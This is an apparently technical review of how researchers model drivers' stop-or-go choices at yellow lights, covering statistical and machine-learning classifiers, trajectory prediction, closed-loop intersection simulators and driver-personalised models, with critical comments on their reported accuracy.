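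A logistic model can have a curved boundary between stopping and going, depending on its inputs. If the only input is the time to the stop line, the boundary is a fixed number of seconds, but if the only input is required deceleration, the boundary is a curve on which distance grows with the square of speed. A well-chosen input can therefore partly replace a more complicated model.

The idea of a fixed number of seconds goes back to Sheffi and Mahmassani (1981), in *A Model of Driver Behavior at High Speed Signalized Intersections*. They assumed that each driver compares the perceived time to the line with a personal critical time, and that both are normally distributed across drivers. This gives a probit model, whose S-shaped curve is nearly identical to the logistic curve. The model needs fewer observations than the stopping curves engineers had been plotting, which require many at every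 distance, because it fits one curve to all the data at once. The fitted curve also gives the edges of the zone directly.

Rakha and colleagues fitted a logistic model to 3,328 decisions at instructed speeds of 45 and 55 mph, using age, gender, time to the line, length of the yellow, and speed relative to the limit. The model correctly classified 82 percent of the decisions, compared with 61 percent for always predicting "stop." It would probably be slightly less accurate on new decisions, since they tested it on the same decisions they used to fit it. But the data contained few easy cases, because they set the light to change when the car was between 2.0 and 4.6 seconds from the line.

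### Boundaries with steps and curves

According to Wei and colleagues, as intersection sensors produced more data, researchers turned to machine learning to avoid the older models' assumptions. The machine learning methods differ mainly in the shape of the boundary they can fit between stop and go decisions.

A classification tree, which Elmitiny and colleagues used in 2010, divides the cases by one input at a time. It might first separate cars more than 60 m from the stop line, then divide the nearer ones at 50 km/h, then divide the faster group again by distance. For each final group, the tree predicts the decision that most of its drivers made. On a graph of speed and distance, the boundary between stopping and going forms steps rather than a sloping line, and an input can matter in some parts of the graph but not others. Speed might make no difference at 10 m, where nearly everyone goes,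 but a large difference at 50 m. Trees are easy to read, but changing a few training cases can move a step by several metres.

A random forest reduces this instability by growing hundreds of trees, each trained on a random resample of the data, with only a random subset of the inputs available at each split. The share of trees that predict "go" then changes fairly smoothly with distance and speed. AdaBoost also combines simple models, usually very small trees, but builds them in sequence and gives more weight to the cases that earlier models misclassified.

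A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between drivers who stopped and those who went, with a penalty for each case on the wrong side. With a suitable kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are, the boundary can be curved. The model outputs a score relative to the boundary, and converting that score to a probability takes a separate step.

*Modelling Driver Behaviour at Urban Signalised Intersections Using Logistic Regression* (Alomari, Al-Mistarehi and colleagues, 2023) used 2,168 observations to test random forests, AdaBoost, support vector machines and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the decisions of the most similar recorded drivers. Predictions were most accurate for drivers who went through and least accurate for those who ran the red. Only 7 percent of the drivers ran the red, about 150 cases, so there were few examples to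 train on.

A small neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each, and can approximate almost any smooth boundary between stopping and going. Khoshkdahan and colleagues built one for Karlsruhe with three such layers, which outputs the probability of going. They trained its few thousand weights on about 235 runs. To keep the network from fitting chance patterns in those runs, they switched off a random 10 percent of its units at each training step and penalised large weights.

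Drivers at the same distance and speed don't all make the same decision, which limits the accuracy of any model that uses only those two inputs, whatever the method. If 60 percent of drivers go from a certain distance and speed, such a model can be right about at most 60 percent of them. A more flexible decision boundary helps where a simple boundary is in the wrong place, but with two well-chosen inputs the simple boundary may not be far off.

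### What decided the choice in Karlsruhe

Before training the network, Khoshkdahan and colleagues analysed their 392 free decisions with a hierarchical logistic model. It adds one term to the ordinary formula:

*g* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + *u*(driver)

The extra term *u* is a personal intercept, which raises or lowers one driver's odds of going in every situation. The model assumes that these intercepts follow a normal distribution around zero, and estimates them together with the coefficients. A driver with an intercept of +1 has a 73 percent chance of going in a situation where the average driver has a 50 percent chance. Each of the 30 drivers contributed about 13 decisions, and the intercepts also account for the fact that decisions by the same person are not independent. But a new driver's intercept is unknown, so at an ordinary traffic light the model can predict only for drivers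 in general.

They marked a "hesitation band" where the predicted probability of going was between 40 and 60 percent, much narrower than the indecision zone's 10 to 90 percent. The band was concentrated at required decelerations of about 2 to 4 m/s². The 274 runs where drivers stopped required an average deceleration of 1.99 m/s², and the hardest fifth required 2.58 to 4.15 m/s². The example car would need to brake at 3.5 m/s² to stop, which puts it in the range where Karlsruhe drivers were least predictable, although it could easily have reached the line during the yellow.

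Drivers switched from stopping to going at a higher level of required braking when they were farther from the line (about 3 to 4 m/s²) than when they were closer (about 2 to 3 m/s²). At least part of this difference arises because the calculation leaves out reaction time, which adds most to the required braking when the line is only a couple of seconds away.

In Virginia, too, the switching point stayed nearly constant in seconds. At 45 mph, half of the drivers stopped if they were 3.1 seconds from the line when the light turned yellow. At 55 mph, the figure was 3.2 seconds. The deceleration required to stop from these points rose by almost a fifth, from about 3.2 to 3.8 m/s².

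Yet in the hierarchical model, required deceleration was the most influential input. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured influence by the average marginal effect, the average change in the predicted probability of going when one input changes and the others stay fixed. They suggest that drivers may unconsciously judge how hard they would have to brake. That is plausible, but the ranking is weak evidence for it, because required deceleration is calculated from distance and speed and cannot change while both stay fixed. When inputs overlap like this, different estimates of their separate effects can fit the data equally well.

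Gender changed the predicted probability by 7.7 percentage points in this model, and age did not change it. Neither result is reliable enough to apply elsewhere. In Virginia, men were more likely than women to stop, but an earlier experiment with 60 drivers on the same road found the opposite. With two or three dozen participants, a few unusually bold or cautious people can produce an apparent difference between the sexes. Drivers aged 60 and over stopped more often on that road when the light turned yellow as they were close to the stop line.

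### Comparing the inputs

To see how well the network predicts when it receives only some of the inputs, Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested 19 input combinations, each on a random split and on held-out drivers. The "always stop" rows follow from their published rates, which imply 110 stops in 157 test runs for the random split and 111 in 149 for the held-out drivers.

| Inputs | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, held-out drivers | Precision for "go", held-out drivers |
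|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "stop") | 70.1% | 74.5% | none predicted |
| Speed | 59.9% | 60.4% | 34.8% |
| Distance | 79.0% | 79.2% | 55.6% |
| Required deceleration | 84.1% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| Time to the stop line | 91.1% | 83.2% | 60.3% |
| Speed and distance | 89.8% | 84.6% | 62.3% |
| Speed and time to the stop line | 90.4% | 84.6% | 62.3% |
| Speed and required deceleration | 92.4% | 87.9% | 68.5% |
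| All four, plus age and gender | 90.4% | 83.9% | 61.3% |

When the network was given only speed, it did worse than always predicting "stop". Training gave extra weight to the rarer "go" decisions, which made the network more likely to predict "go", and speed is a poor predictor of which drivers will go.

On the random split, time to the stop line was clearly the best single input, predicting 11 more of the 157 runs correctly than required deceleration did. The shifting braking limit explains why. Suppose drivers switch at 2.5 m/s² when travelling at 40 km/h and at 3.5 m/s² at 70 km/h, the middles of the two ranges above. Those points are 2.2 and 2.8 seconds from the line. The limit rises by 40 percent in m/s² but only 25 percent in seconds, so a single cutoff in seconds misclassifies fewer drivers. This doesn't contradict the hierarchical model, where required deceleration could work together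 with speed and distance. The ranking of the two inputs is also uncertain, since required deceleration got one more run right than time did on held-out drivers.

The pairs are harder to rank than the table suggests. Any two of distance, speed, time to the line and required deceleration determine the other two, so every pair contains the same information. Speed with required deceleration beat speed with distance by four runs on the random split and five on held-out drivers. That lead may be partly real, because the network doesn't have to learn to square the speed. It is probably also partly luck, because this pair was the best of 19 combinations and was chosen and scored on the same runs. Adding age and gender to it lowered the accuracy in both tests.

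The 92.4 percent accuracy is 22 percentage points better than always answering "stop". On held-out drivers, who happened to stop more often, the gain was 13 points. Precision for "go" fell further, from 83.0 percent in the random split (9 of 53 "go" predictions wrong) to 68.5 percent in the held-out test (17 of 54 wrong).

This loss seems to have come from a cutoff that was too low for the new drivers, who were more inclined to stop. The network separated their goes from their stops slightly better than before, with the AUC rising from 0.964 to 0.979. Losing knowledge of individual drivers, which Khoshkdahan and colleagues think caused the loss, would probably have lowered the AUC too. A higher cutoff would have removed some of the false "go" predictions, but an operator could choose it only after observing some of the drivers at that site.

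Of the 95 held-out runs where the network predicted "stop", the driver went in only one, though with so few runs the true rate could still be above 5 percent. This kind of error endangers cross traffic. Nearly a third of the "go" predictions were wrong, which is the kind of error that endangers a following vehicle.

### What position and speed leave out

In ordinary driving, unlike on the empty test road in Karlsruhe, two drivers at the same speed and distance from the light may face quite different situations. To measure some of these differences, the Federal Highway Administration's *VASTO* (2015) tested 99 drivers in a simulator. Each made three drives through 24 intersections, and at eight of these the light turned yellow at a difficult moment.

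**Other vehicles.** At those eight intersections, a car in the next lane kept just ahead of the driver and then either stopped or went through. Drivers went through 36 percent of the time when that car did and 32 percent of the time when it stopped. The difference is small but statistically significant, and only 13 percent of drivers thought the other car had influenced them. *Analysis of Driver Behavior in Dilemma Zones at Signalized Intersections* (Gates, Noyce and colleagues, 2007) also found that, in real traffic, red-light running was more common when cars in adjacent lanes went through, and when no pedestrians, bicycles or vehicles were waiting to cross or turn.

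Another car in the same lane, whether ahead or behind, can affect a driver's decision. In Virginia, Rakha and colleagues had one of their own cars drive about 2 seconds ahead of or behind the participant. At 55 mph, drivers were slightly more likely to go if they had just seen the car ahead go through. They were also slightly more likely to go if a car was close behind them, possibly because they feared being hit from behind. Neither effect was significant at 45 mph.

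Studies disagree about how vehicle type affects the decision to stop or go. Gates and colleagues found heavy vehicles more likely than cars to run a red light, which makes sense if they are harder to stop. Alomari and colleagues found that vehicle type had no effect on whether drivers went through. Bajracharya and Shahi (2026), in *Modeling Driver Stop/Go Decisions in the Dilemma Zone During Amber Signal Phase*, found bus drivers more likely to go, which they attribute to aggressive driving and competition for passengers. Li and colleagues conclude that drivers of large vehicles were less likely to go, but their text and table define the vehicle-type variable in opposite ways, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. A coefficient for trucks or buses probably has to be estimated with data from the place where the model will be used.

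**Wet roads.** *Modeling the Dynamics of Driver's Dilemma Zone Perception Using Machine Learning Methods* (Abbas, Ghanipoor Machiani and colleagues, 2014) cites tests on the same Virginia road in which fewer drivers stopped when the pavement was wet. The zone of disagreement began 0.1 seconds farther from the line, which is only 2 m at 20 m/s. A review that Rakha and colleagues summarise found no significant effect of bad weather on red-light running. Stopping requires the same deceleration on a wet road, but the tyres have less grip, so a small change in behaviour could still change the risk considerably.

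A pedestrian countdown also tells drivers roughly when the yellow will come. In the federal simulator study, drivers went in 41 percent of cases without a countdown. With one, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share was 18 to 38 percent. The printed average of 57 percent lies outside that interval and must be a mistake. Nearly all the drivers who noticed the countdowns said they had used them. Alomari and colleagues found that drivers were less likely to go after a longer green. Abbas and colleagues report a similar result from earlier work, where drivers were more willing to go when green made up a smaller part of the cycle, perhaps to avoid waiting through another cycle.

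**Enforcement cameras.** Drivers in the simulator lost 50 cents of a $10 bonus if a camera caught them running a red. On the first drive, they chose to go in 27 percent of cases with a camera and 28 percent without. By the third drive, they did so in 36 and 42 percent. Only 55 percent of the drivers had noticed any cameras, and the 99 drivers ran the red only three times in total. Real fines are larger, and Rakha and colleagues cite a study of two Philadelphia intersections where cameras reduced violations by 87 to 100 percent, after a longer yellow had already reduced them. Police presence may work differently. In a study that Abbas and colleagues review, it had no direct effect on the choice to stop or go but was associated with different approach speeds, which a model that uses speed would already account for.

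**Hurry.** This had by far the largest effect in the simulator. Half of the drivers heard that they were late for a doctor's appointment and would lose a dollar if they didn't arrive in time. On the first drive they went in 42 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for the others. By the third drive it was 63 percent against 13. Most of the hurried drivers had been late on their first drive and had lost the dollar, which may have taught them to take more chances. (The study's executive summary gives the effect of hurry the wrong way round.)

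We can roughly compare these influences using the Beijing coefficients, if we assume they apply to an American simulator. Being in a hurry on the first drive raised the odds of going as much as being about 13 m closer to the stop line would have. Seeing the car in the next lane go through raised the odds as much as being a little over 1 m closer.

Roadside sensors can detect neighbouring cars and signal controllers can supply the timing, but neither can detect whether a driver is in a hurry. A survey of 1,213 drivers by Abbas and colleagues found nine significant influences, including cameras, police, wet pavement, traffic and knowledge of the intersection, but hurry was not among them. However, hurried drivers cruised faster in simulation, averaging 42.4 mph on the 40 mph road, compared with 38.9 mph for the others, and 57.3 mph on the 55 mph road, compared with 52.7 mph. A model that uses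 speed therefore captures some of the effect of hurry, but it cannot distinguish a driver who always cruises at 42 mph from one who is late today.

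## Predicting how the vehicle moves after the choice

Predicting that a driver will stop does not establish when they will begin to brake, how hard, or where the car will be each second before it stops, all of which matter to the driver behind. Suppose a car is 50 m from the stop line at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) when the light turns yellow. To stop at the line, a driver who brakes evenly from that instant must decelerate at 2.8 m/s², while one who takes a second to react must decelerate at 4.2 m/s². Three seconds after the light changes, the late braker's car is 4.2 m farther along, about the length of a car.

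A "go" prediction doesn't include when the car will cross the stop line or how fast it will be going. *Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Stop-Line Crossing Time and Speed* models both, using 1,465 trajectories from China, where 3 seconds of flashing green commonly precede a 3-second yellow.

### How the Karlsruhe model builds a path

Khoshkdahan and colleagues split their Karlsruhe model into two stages. In the first, the small network from the previous section predicts "stop" or "go" when the light turns yellow. That prediction then stays fixed.

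The second stage is a Transformer, a type of neural network that weighs all the earlier steps in a sequence when it computes the next. Each step produces one acceleration. The inputs are the car's current speed, its distance and time to the stop line, the required deceleration, the acceleration from the previous step, the driver's age and gender, and the first-stage decision with its probability. The model also receives a target, which for a stop is standing still half a metre from the line.

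Fixed rules then adjust the acceleration. One multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the car slows and nears the line, so that braking fades out at the end of a stop. The factor is 0.99 at 10 m from the line and 8 m/s, but 0.28 at 1 m and 1 m/s. Another limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 15 m/s³, which is above the highest value in the recordings, 12.7 m/s³. At ten steps a second, this limit allows acceleration to change by 1.5 m/s² per step, so it rules out impossible jumps but hardly restricts ordinary braking. Braking also can't exceed 10 m/s². A car predicted to stop may not speed up, while one predicted to go may accelerate at up to 3 m/s².

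The new speed and position follow from simple physics. A car at 16.7 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second moves 1.65 m and slows to 16.4 m/s. These values become inputs to the next step, and the process repeats until the car stops or crosses. An error in one step carries over into all later ones.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared this model with three simpler methods. Constant deceleration applies the required deceleration from the onset of yellow. A mixture of primitives blends a few standard motion profiles. A neural differential equation uses a network to learn how the car's motion changes from moment to moment and a numerical solver to add up the changes. The errors below are averages over the predicted paths, and the last column gives the share of stops that ended between 1.5 m before the line and 0.5 m past it.

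| Method | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Speed error (m/s) | Distance error (m) | Stops ending near the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant deceleration | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.40 | 100% |
| Mixture of primitives | 0.86 | 1.78 | 1.47 | 90.0% |
| Neural differential equation | 1.06 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 95.5% |
| Transformer without physical limits | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 98.2% |
| Transformer with physical limits | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 95.5% |

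The constant-deceleration formula always stops the car in the right place, by definition, but predicts the wrong path there. The Transformer's distance error is less than half that of constant deceleration, but its acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² is still a quarter of the average deceleration that the Karlsruhe stops required. Adding physical limits made the paths more accurate but left three more of the 110 test stops outside the band around the line.

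These results come from a random split, so the errors for new drivers could be larger.

### How hard the stop feels

The Karlsruhe drivers rated their stops from 1 (very stressful) to 5 (very comfortable). Ratings fell as peak deceleration rose, with a correlation of −0.68 over all stops and −0.81 over the stops the researchers had ordered. In the ordered stops, ratings fell by about half a point for each additional 1 m/s².

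To turn the ratings into bands, Khoshkdahan and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the peak decelerations that received each rating. Every curve had its own centre and spread, and its height reflected how common the rating was. They generally placed the boundary between two neighbouring ratings where the two curves crossed:

| Rating | Peak deceleration |
|---|---|
| 5 (very comfortable) | below 4.07 m/s² |
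| 4 | 4.07 to 5.15 m/s² |
| 3 | 5.15 to 7.54 m/s² |
| 2 | 7.54 to 9.11 m/s² |
| 1 (very stressful) | above 9.11 m/s² |

The boundaries in the middle are the least certain. For peak decelerations between 1.5 and 3 m/s², two stops picked at random had about a 75 percent chance of sharing a rating. Between 4.5 and 6 m/s², the chance was only 39 percent. Younger drivers also generally gave lower ratings than older ones for the same braking, so one set of bands can't fit everyone. All the ratings came from people who were braking the car themselves and knew the braking was coming. A passenger might find the same stop less comfortable.

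The Transformer's braking prediction, made before the driver touched the brake, matched the driver's comfort level in 84.5 percent of stops. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how common each level was. Even the hardest fifth of the voluntary stops required a deceleration of no more than 4.15 m/s². Actual peaks are higher than the required deceleration, but many stops probably still fell in the most comfortable band, and a model that always predicted that band might also have scored well. The predicted braking was also smoother than the real braking, so it could miss short, hard peaks.

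### When the decision is wrong

The whole predicted path depends on the first-stage decision, and later steps can't revise it. Suppose the model predicts "stop" for the car 50 m from the line, but the driver keeps going at 60 km/h. If the predicted braking starts after one second, the real car is 2 m ahead of the prediction two seconds after the onset of yellow, 8 m ahead after three seconds and 19 m ahead after four. The gaps are just as large if the model predicts "go" and the driver brakes. A following vehicle that relied on that prediction would expect open road where there is a nearly stationary car. New measurements would reveal either mistake once the driver started braking or failed to brake as predicted, but the Karlsruhe model predicts only once.

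The model's published errors seem to leave out most of the effect of wrong first-stage decisions. In the random-split test, the first stage at its best predicted that 9 of the 110 drivers who stopped would go. Yet one version of the second stage predicted that all 110 would stop near the line, which is very unlikely if it had the wrong decision for nine of them. The second stage was probably given the true decision in those cases. If so, the errors of 0.5 m/s² and 0.63 m show how well the model predicts a path once the choice is known.

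Khoshkdahan and colleagues also tested the second stage without the decision as an input. The acceleration error rose to between 0.96 and 1.34 m/s², depending on the other inputs. That is up to 2.6 times the error with the decision, and worse than assuming constant deceleration. They conclude that the Transformer cannot infer the driver's intention by itself. But if the full model sometimes received the true decision, part of the difference comes from giving it the correct answer, which the other model had to predict.

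When several paths are possible, a model tends to predict their average because that minimises the prediction error, as *Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles with Maneuver based LSTMs* (2018) explains. If half of all drivers in the example would stop and half would go, then five seconds after the onset of yellow, half would be standing at the line and the rest would be 33 m past it. Predicting either outcome would be right for half the drivers and wrong by 33 m for the others, for an average squared error of 556 m². Predicting the midpoint would be wrong by 16.7 m for every driver, but the squared error would be only 278 m².

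The midpoint has the car crossing the middle of the intersection at 30 km/h a second after the light has turned red, which neither driver would do. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) shows the same effect in a trained model that could output only one path. The model predicted roughly the average of driving straight on and turning right. The review *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction For Autonomous Driving Applications* (2019) illustrates a case where a car following the average of two valid manoeuvres would hit the vehicle in front.

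The remedy is to predict several paths. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (Li, Balaci and colleagues, 2026) sorts the paths of simulated cars into twelve patterns. From two seconds of a car's motion, the method builds a four-second path for each pattern by blending recorded paths that fit both the pattern and the motion so far. Of the twelve, the path closest to the car's actual path had a mean squared error of 0.36 m², compared with 2.47 m² for assuming constant velocity. Removing the term that ties each path to its pattern raised the error to 1.29 m². It also made the twelve calculations identical, so the comparison is partly between the best of twelve guesses and a single guess. In use, nobody can tell in advance which path will be closest.

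Adding correct constraints on where the car would be at given times reduced the error to 0.20, but inaccurate constraints inferred from the car's earlier motion raised it to 0.48.

At a yellow light, predicting two paths may be enough if each has a probability. The Karlsruhe model could produce both paths by running its second stage once for "stop" and once for "go", with the first stage supplying the probabilities. Those probabilities would need correcting before use, because the way the network was trained biases it towards "go".

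### Simulating every car at an intersection

Traffic engineers test signal timings in simulators such as SUMO, an open-source program that moves cars by hand-written rules. Its drivers vary less than real ones, so researchers are trying to replace the rules with models that learn from trajectories. These models run in a closed loop, where each car's predicted position becomes part of the situation that it and its neighbours respond to in the next step. Small errors can therefore build up for as long as a car is in the simulation.

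Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics*, tested two such models on a digital copy of an intersection in Gainesville, Florida. They trained both on SUMO traffic. SUMO then controlled each new car for two seconds before the model took over, for a total of 1,026 cars in a little over an hour. Besides position errors, the researchers counted:

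- cars that crossed the stop line on red, including those turning right
- cars that moved at 8 km/h or less for at least two seconds in the middle of the intersection
- cars that failed to move off properly on green
- near-collisions, where two vehicles would have hit each other within 4 seconds at their current speeds and paths.

The baseline model and an improved one, which also encoded each car's position relative to the intersection, both had low position errors. But 15.2 percent of cars ran the red light in the baseline model, and 14.8 percent did in the improved one. No cars in the SUMO reference data ran a red light, so this behavior did not come from the training examples.

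The totals also don't show where the violations occurred. They were on all three approaches in the baseline model, but in the improved model all 152 were on the westbound approach, where 44 percent of cars ran the red light. An engineer using the improved model to compare signal timings would get badly wrong results for that approach and might not notice from the average.

The improved model reduced stops in the middle of the intersection from the baseline's 47 to 1. Ranjan and colleagues treated these stops as dangerous errors because, they said, no car in the test had to wait for another. But in the reference results of their follow-up paper, *IntTrajSim* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025), SUMO's own cars made 44 such stops, all while turning left from the westbound approach, and they may have been giving way to oncoming traffic. The baseline made 35 of its 47 stops during the same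 turn, so it may have reproduced correct behaviour that the improved model lost.

### Why a small average error can hide a violation

Position error doesn't measure whether a car obeys the signal. A car that should stop half a metre before the line but stops half a metre past it has an error of only 1 m, yet it has run the red, while one that stops 5 m too early has a larger error but breaks no law. Average errors also include many easy moments, such as cars waiting in a queue. A typical test covers only two seconds from a car's true position, while a car in the Gainesville simulation spends about 28 seconds at the intersection.

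In 2026 the same group compared IntTrajSim, the 2025 follow-up model, with a new model, Enactor, on a modified version of the intersection with fewer lanes. The average position error over two seconds was 0.122 m for IntTrajSim and 0.128 m for Enactor. In closed loop, IntTrajSim produced 278 red-light violations and Enactor produced one.

Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) made three main changes for Enactor in *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections*. They described positions by distance and angle from the centre of the intersection. During training, they gradually replaced the true recent positions with the model's own predictions, so that it learned to continue from its own mistakes. They also gave each car the position of the rear bumper of the car ahead. The results for the original intersection, with 1,026 cars in each run, show the effect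 of adding the bumper position separately from that of the other changes. A near-collision here means that a collision was less than 1 second away.

| Model | Red-light violations | Stops in mid-intersection | Failures to move on green | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO (reference) | 0 | 44 | 0 | 32 |
| Improved 2025 model | 152 | 1 | 197 | 604 |
| IntTrajSim | 169 | 1 | 0 | 378 |
| Enactor without the bumper position | 199 | 7 | 37 | 577 |
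| Enactor | 5 | 16 | 4 | 366 |

Training Enactor on its own predictions was not enough to make it stop at red lights. Without the bumper position, it ran more reds than IntTrajSim. This version slowed down in the right situations but often overshot the stopping point, and Ranjan and colleagues think the model uses the bumper position to determine where to finish braking. This makes sense for cars in a queue, but it explains less about the first car at the line, which has no car ahead to follow.

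Simulated traffic can flow realistically even when vehicles break the law. The version without the bumper position had 199 violations, yet its average travel time was within a second of SUMO's, and its speeds were slightly closer to SUMO's than the full model's were. Even the full model still produced more than eleven times as many near-collisions as SUMO.

### From simulated to real drivers

A simulator trained on SUMO should produce no red-light violations. But real drivers do run red lights, and they differ in when they stop, so a model that has learned SUMO's rules perfectly has learned little about how people drive in the indecision zone.

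Ranjan and colleagues also trained Enactor on 54 minutes of video from a real intersection and tested it on the next six. Its predictions were off by 0.8 m after two seconds and 2.0 m after ten, compared with 1.0 m and 3.6 m for the best method that assumed constant speed. The test was not closed-loop, so there is no count of violations. The researchers inferred the signal's colours from when the traffic moved. This makes the data poorly suited to studying yellow lights, because the inferred timing of the yellow depends on the behaviour the model is supposed to predict.

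In *IntersectioNDE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a closed-loop simulator on 23.6 hours of real traffic at a signalised intersection in China. They compared the simulated speeds and distances between road users with the real ones and measured position errors, but none of these measures would show whether a simulated car had crossed on red.

Larger simulators learn from recordings made by autonomous test vehicles in many places. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a widely used benchmark for these simulators, had no measure of red-light running until 2025. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the new measure counts for only 5 percent of the total score. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found violation rates of 3.5 and 3.9 percent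 in two leading simulators. They added a second network that scores each possible next move and makes unreasonable ones less likely. This lowered the rates to between 2.1 and 2.3 percent, but the benchmark's realism score fell from about 0.76 to 0.72. They argue that the score rewards similarity to recordings that often don't show why a driver acted. A developer who tuned a simulator only for this score would have had little reason to fix its red-light running.

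A simulation with fewer violations is not always more realistic, however. Wang and colleagues found traffic-rule violations in 20.7 percent of scenes when they replayed the recorded traffic, though some of these violations may be errors in the recordings. *SceneDiffuser++* (2025) therefore compares how often simulated and recorded vehicles violate traffic lights, using a measure that is zero when the two distributions are identical. The mismatch grew from 0.16 in 30-second simulations to 0.22 in five-minute ones, which cover only a few signal cycles.

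## Models adjusted to the individual driver

When a car slows slightly around the onset of yellow, its driver may have already decided to stop, or may still be undecided and end up going. Wei and colleagues built VISTA-DZ on the claim that the same approach to an intersection can reflect different intentions in different drivers, so a model should also receive information about the driver's past behavior. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found in Karlsruhe that age and gender are a poor substitute for that information.

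The four response types that Chang and colleagues described in Maryland look like early support for the claim. They had 665 usable observations out of 732, and classified each by whether the driver stopped or went and whether the driver was more or less than four seconds from the stop line. Among drivers closer than four seconds, 301 went (a "normal pass") and 38 stopped ("conservative"). Among those farther away, 278 stopped (a "normal stop") and 48 went ("aggressive").

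But the researchers saw each driver only once, so the types describe single responses rather than people. Someone who always goes when less than 4.5 seconds from the stop line would be classed as normal if the light changed at 3.5 seconds and as aggressive if it changed at 4.2. The researchers also used the same four-second threshold at every intersection, although some had a 5-second yellow. Of the 48 aggressive drivers, 40 were less than 5 seconds away, and with the longer yellow they could have reached the line before red without speeding up. Chang and colleagues also concluded that men were more likely to be aggressive, but the rates were 8.0 percent for men and 6.9 percent for women, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

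Researchers have to watch the same person many times to separate that person's habits from the effects of the situation. *Statistical and Behavioral Modeling of Driver Behavior on Signalized Intersection Approaches* (Amer, 2010) used 3,454 approaches on the Virginia test road to build a model that gives each simulated driver a separate set of parameters. The method preserves the correlations between parameters, so it doesn't create drivers with combinations of traits that real people lack. This gives a traffic simulator a realistic mix of drivers, but it doesn't predict what a particular real driver will do.

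Driving style can also be measured separately from the yellow-light decision. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Yellow light decision based on driving style*, compared 64 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. Drivers with a "maladjusted" style went through the yellow in 81 percent of cases, and those with an "adapted" style in 44 percent. The difference is large, but it is between two groups, and a model for one driver needs more detailed information.

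### Four drivers in a simulator

Qin and colleagues recorded 30 approaches by each of four drivers. Driver 1 chose to go in 21 of them and Driver 3 in only 7, although their average speeds when they decided were similar, at 67 and 62 km/h. The starting conditions varied at random, so the two didn't face identical situations, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Driver 1 seldom stopped from within 70 m of the line, while Driver 3 was willing to brake from 40 m. The fastest driver, at 78 km/h, went in 15 of 30 approaches, so speed didn't explain the differences. Qin and colleagues also found that the same driver sometimes chose differently in similar situations, a variation that no driver profile can remove.

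Their model is a Transformer that receives the car's speed, its distance from the line and the time since the onset of yellow. It uses attention, which weights each moment of the approach by how relevant it appears to be. In the personalised version, the weights also depend on the driver's average speed, distance from the line and time into the yellow at the moment of decision. Driver 1 decided at an average of 48 m from the line, for example, so the network can learn to give more weight to moments when Driver 1's car is near that point.

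| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Driver 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.7% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Transformer without the averages | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Transformer with the averages | 93.3% | 86.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

Qin and colleagues report relative improvements in accuracy of 3.7 to 12.6 percent over the ordinary Transformer. The largest comes from a separate test on a random selection of the data, where accuracy rose 10.5 percentage points, from 83.3 to 93.8 percent. If each driver's figure covers 30 approaches, as the percentages suggest, the averages helped the model predict one more approach correctly for Driver 1 and two more for each of the others.

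The three averages also appear to summarise all 30 of a driver's approaches, including those in the test. Because only four people took part, the averages could simply identify the driver. A network that associates "48 m" with Driver 1 can learn that this driver usually goes, without learning anything about drivers in general. Testing whether this happens requires more drivers. Wei and colleagues used simulator data from 20 drivers for VISTA-DZ, and they credit that data to the 2025 journal version of the study by Qin and colleagues.

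### How VISTA-DZ uses a driver's past

VISTA-DZ first plots all the driver's past approaches on one graph, with distance to the stop line and speed as the axes. Colour shows acceleration, and line style shows whether the driver stopped or went. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, then receives the plot and six statistics. These include how often the driver went and the average speed, distance and time at which the driver decided. Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, a model with about seven billion parameters.

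The vision-language model then writes a short description of the driver's usual decisions, aggressiveness, braking style and consistency. A second language model converts the description into 384 numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. These numbers are the driver profile, which stays the same for every prediction about that driver.

Drivers are described in words because simple averages can hide differences between them. Two drivers may both go half the time, but one switches between stopping and going at a consistent distance, while the other alternates between early stops and late dashes. A written description can mention this difference, but it can also be wrong or vague, and Wei and colleagues don't report checking the descriptions against the drivers' actual behaviour.

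A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, runs through the three seconds of the current approach forwards and backwards. It produces 256 numbers, called features, for each of the 93 steps.

The profile affects the prediction in two places, one of which is attention. The network scores every step by comparing it with the profile, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 100 percent. If there were only three steps, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 67, 24 and 9 percent. Another driver's profile might produce scores of 0, 1 and 2, which would put most of the weight on the last step. VISTA-DZ does this four times in parallel, with different learned comparisons, and averages the results into a single set of 256 features.

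The profile then rescales and shifts each feature:

new value = (1 + *γ*) × old value + *β*

The network calculates *γ* and *β* from the profile, separately for each feature. Suppose *β* is zero and one feature has a value of 0.5 when a car brakes gently. If the driver's gentle braking usually leads to a stop, *γ* might be 0.4, which raises the feature to 0.7. If the driver often brakes gently and then goes, *γ* might be −0.6, which lowers the feature to 0.2. The same braking therefore affects the prediction much more for the first driver than for the second. The last layers of the network use the adjusted features to predict both the decision and the time at which the driver makes it.

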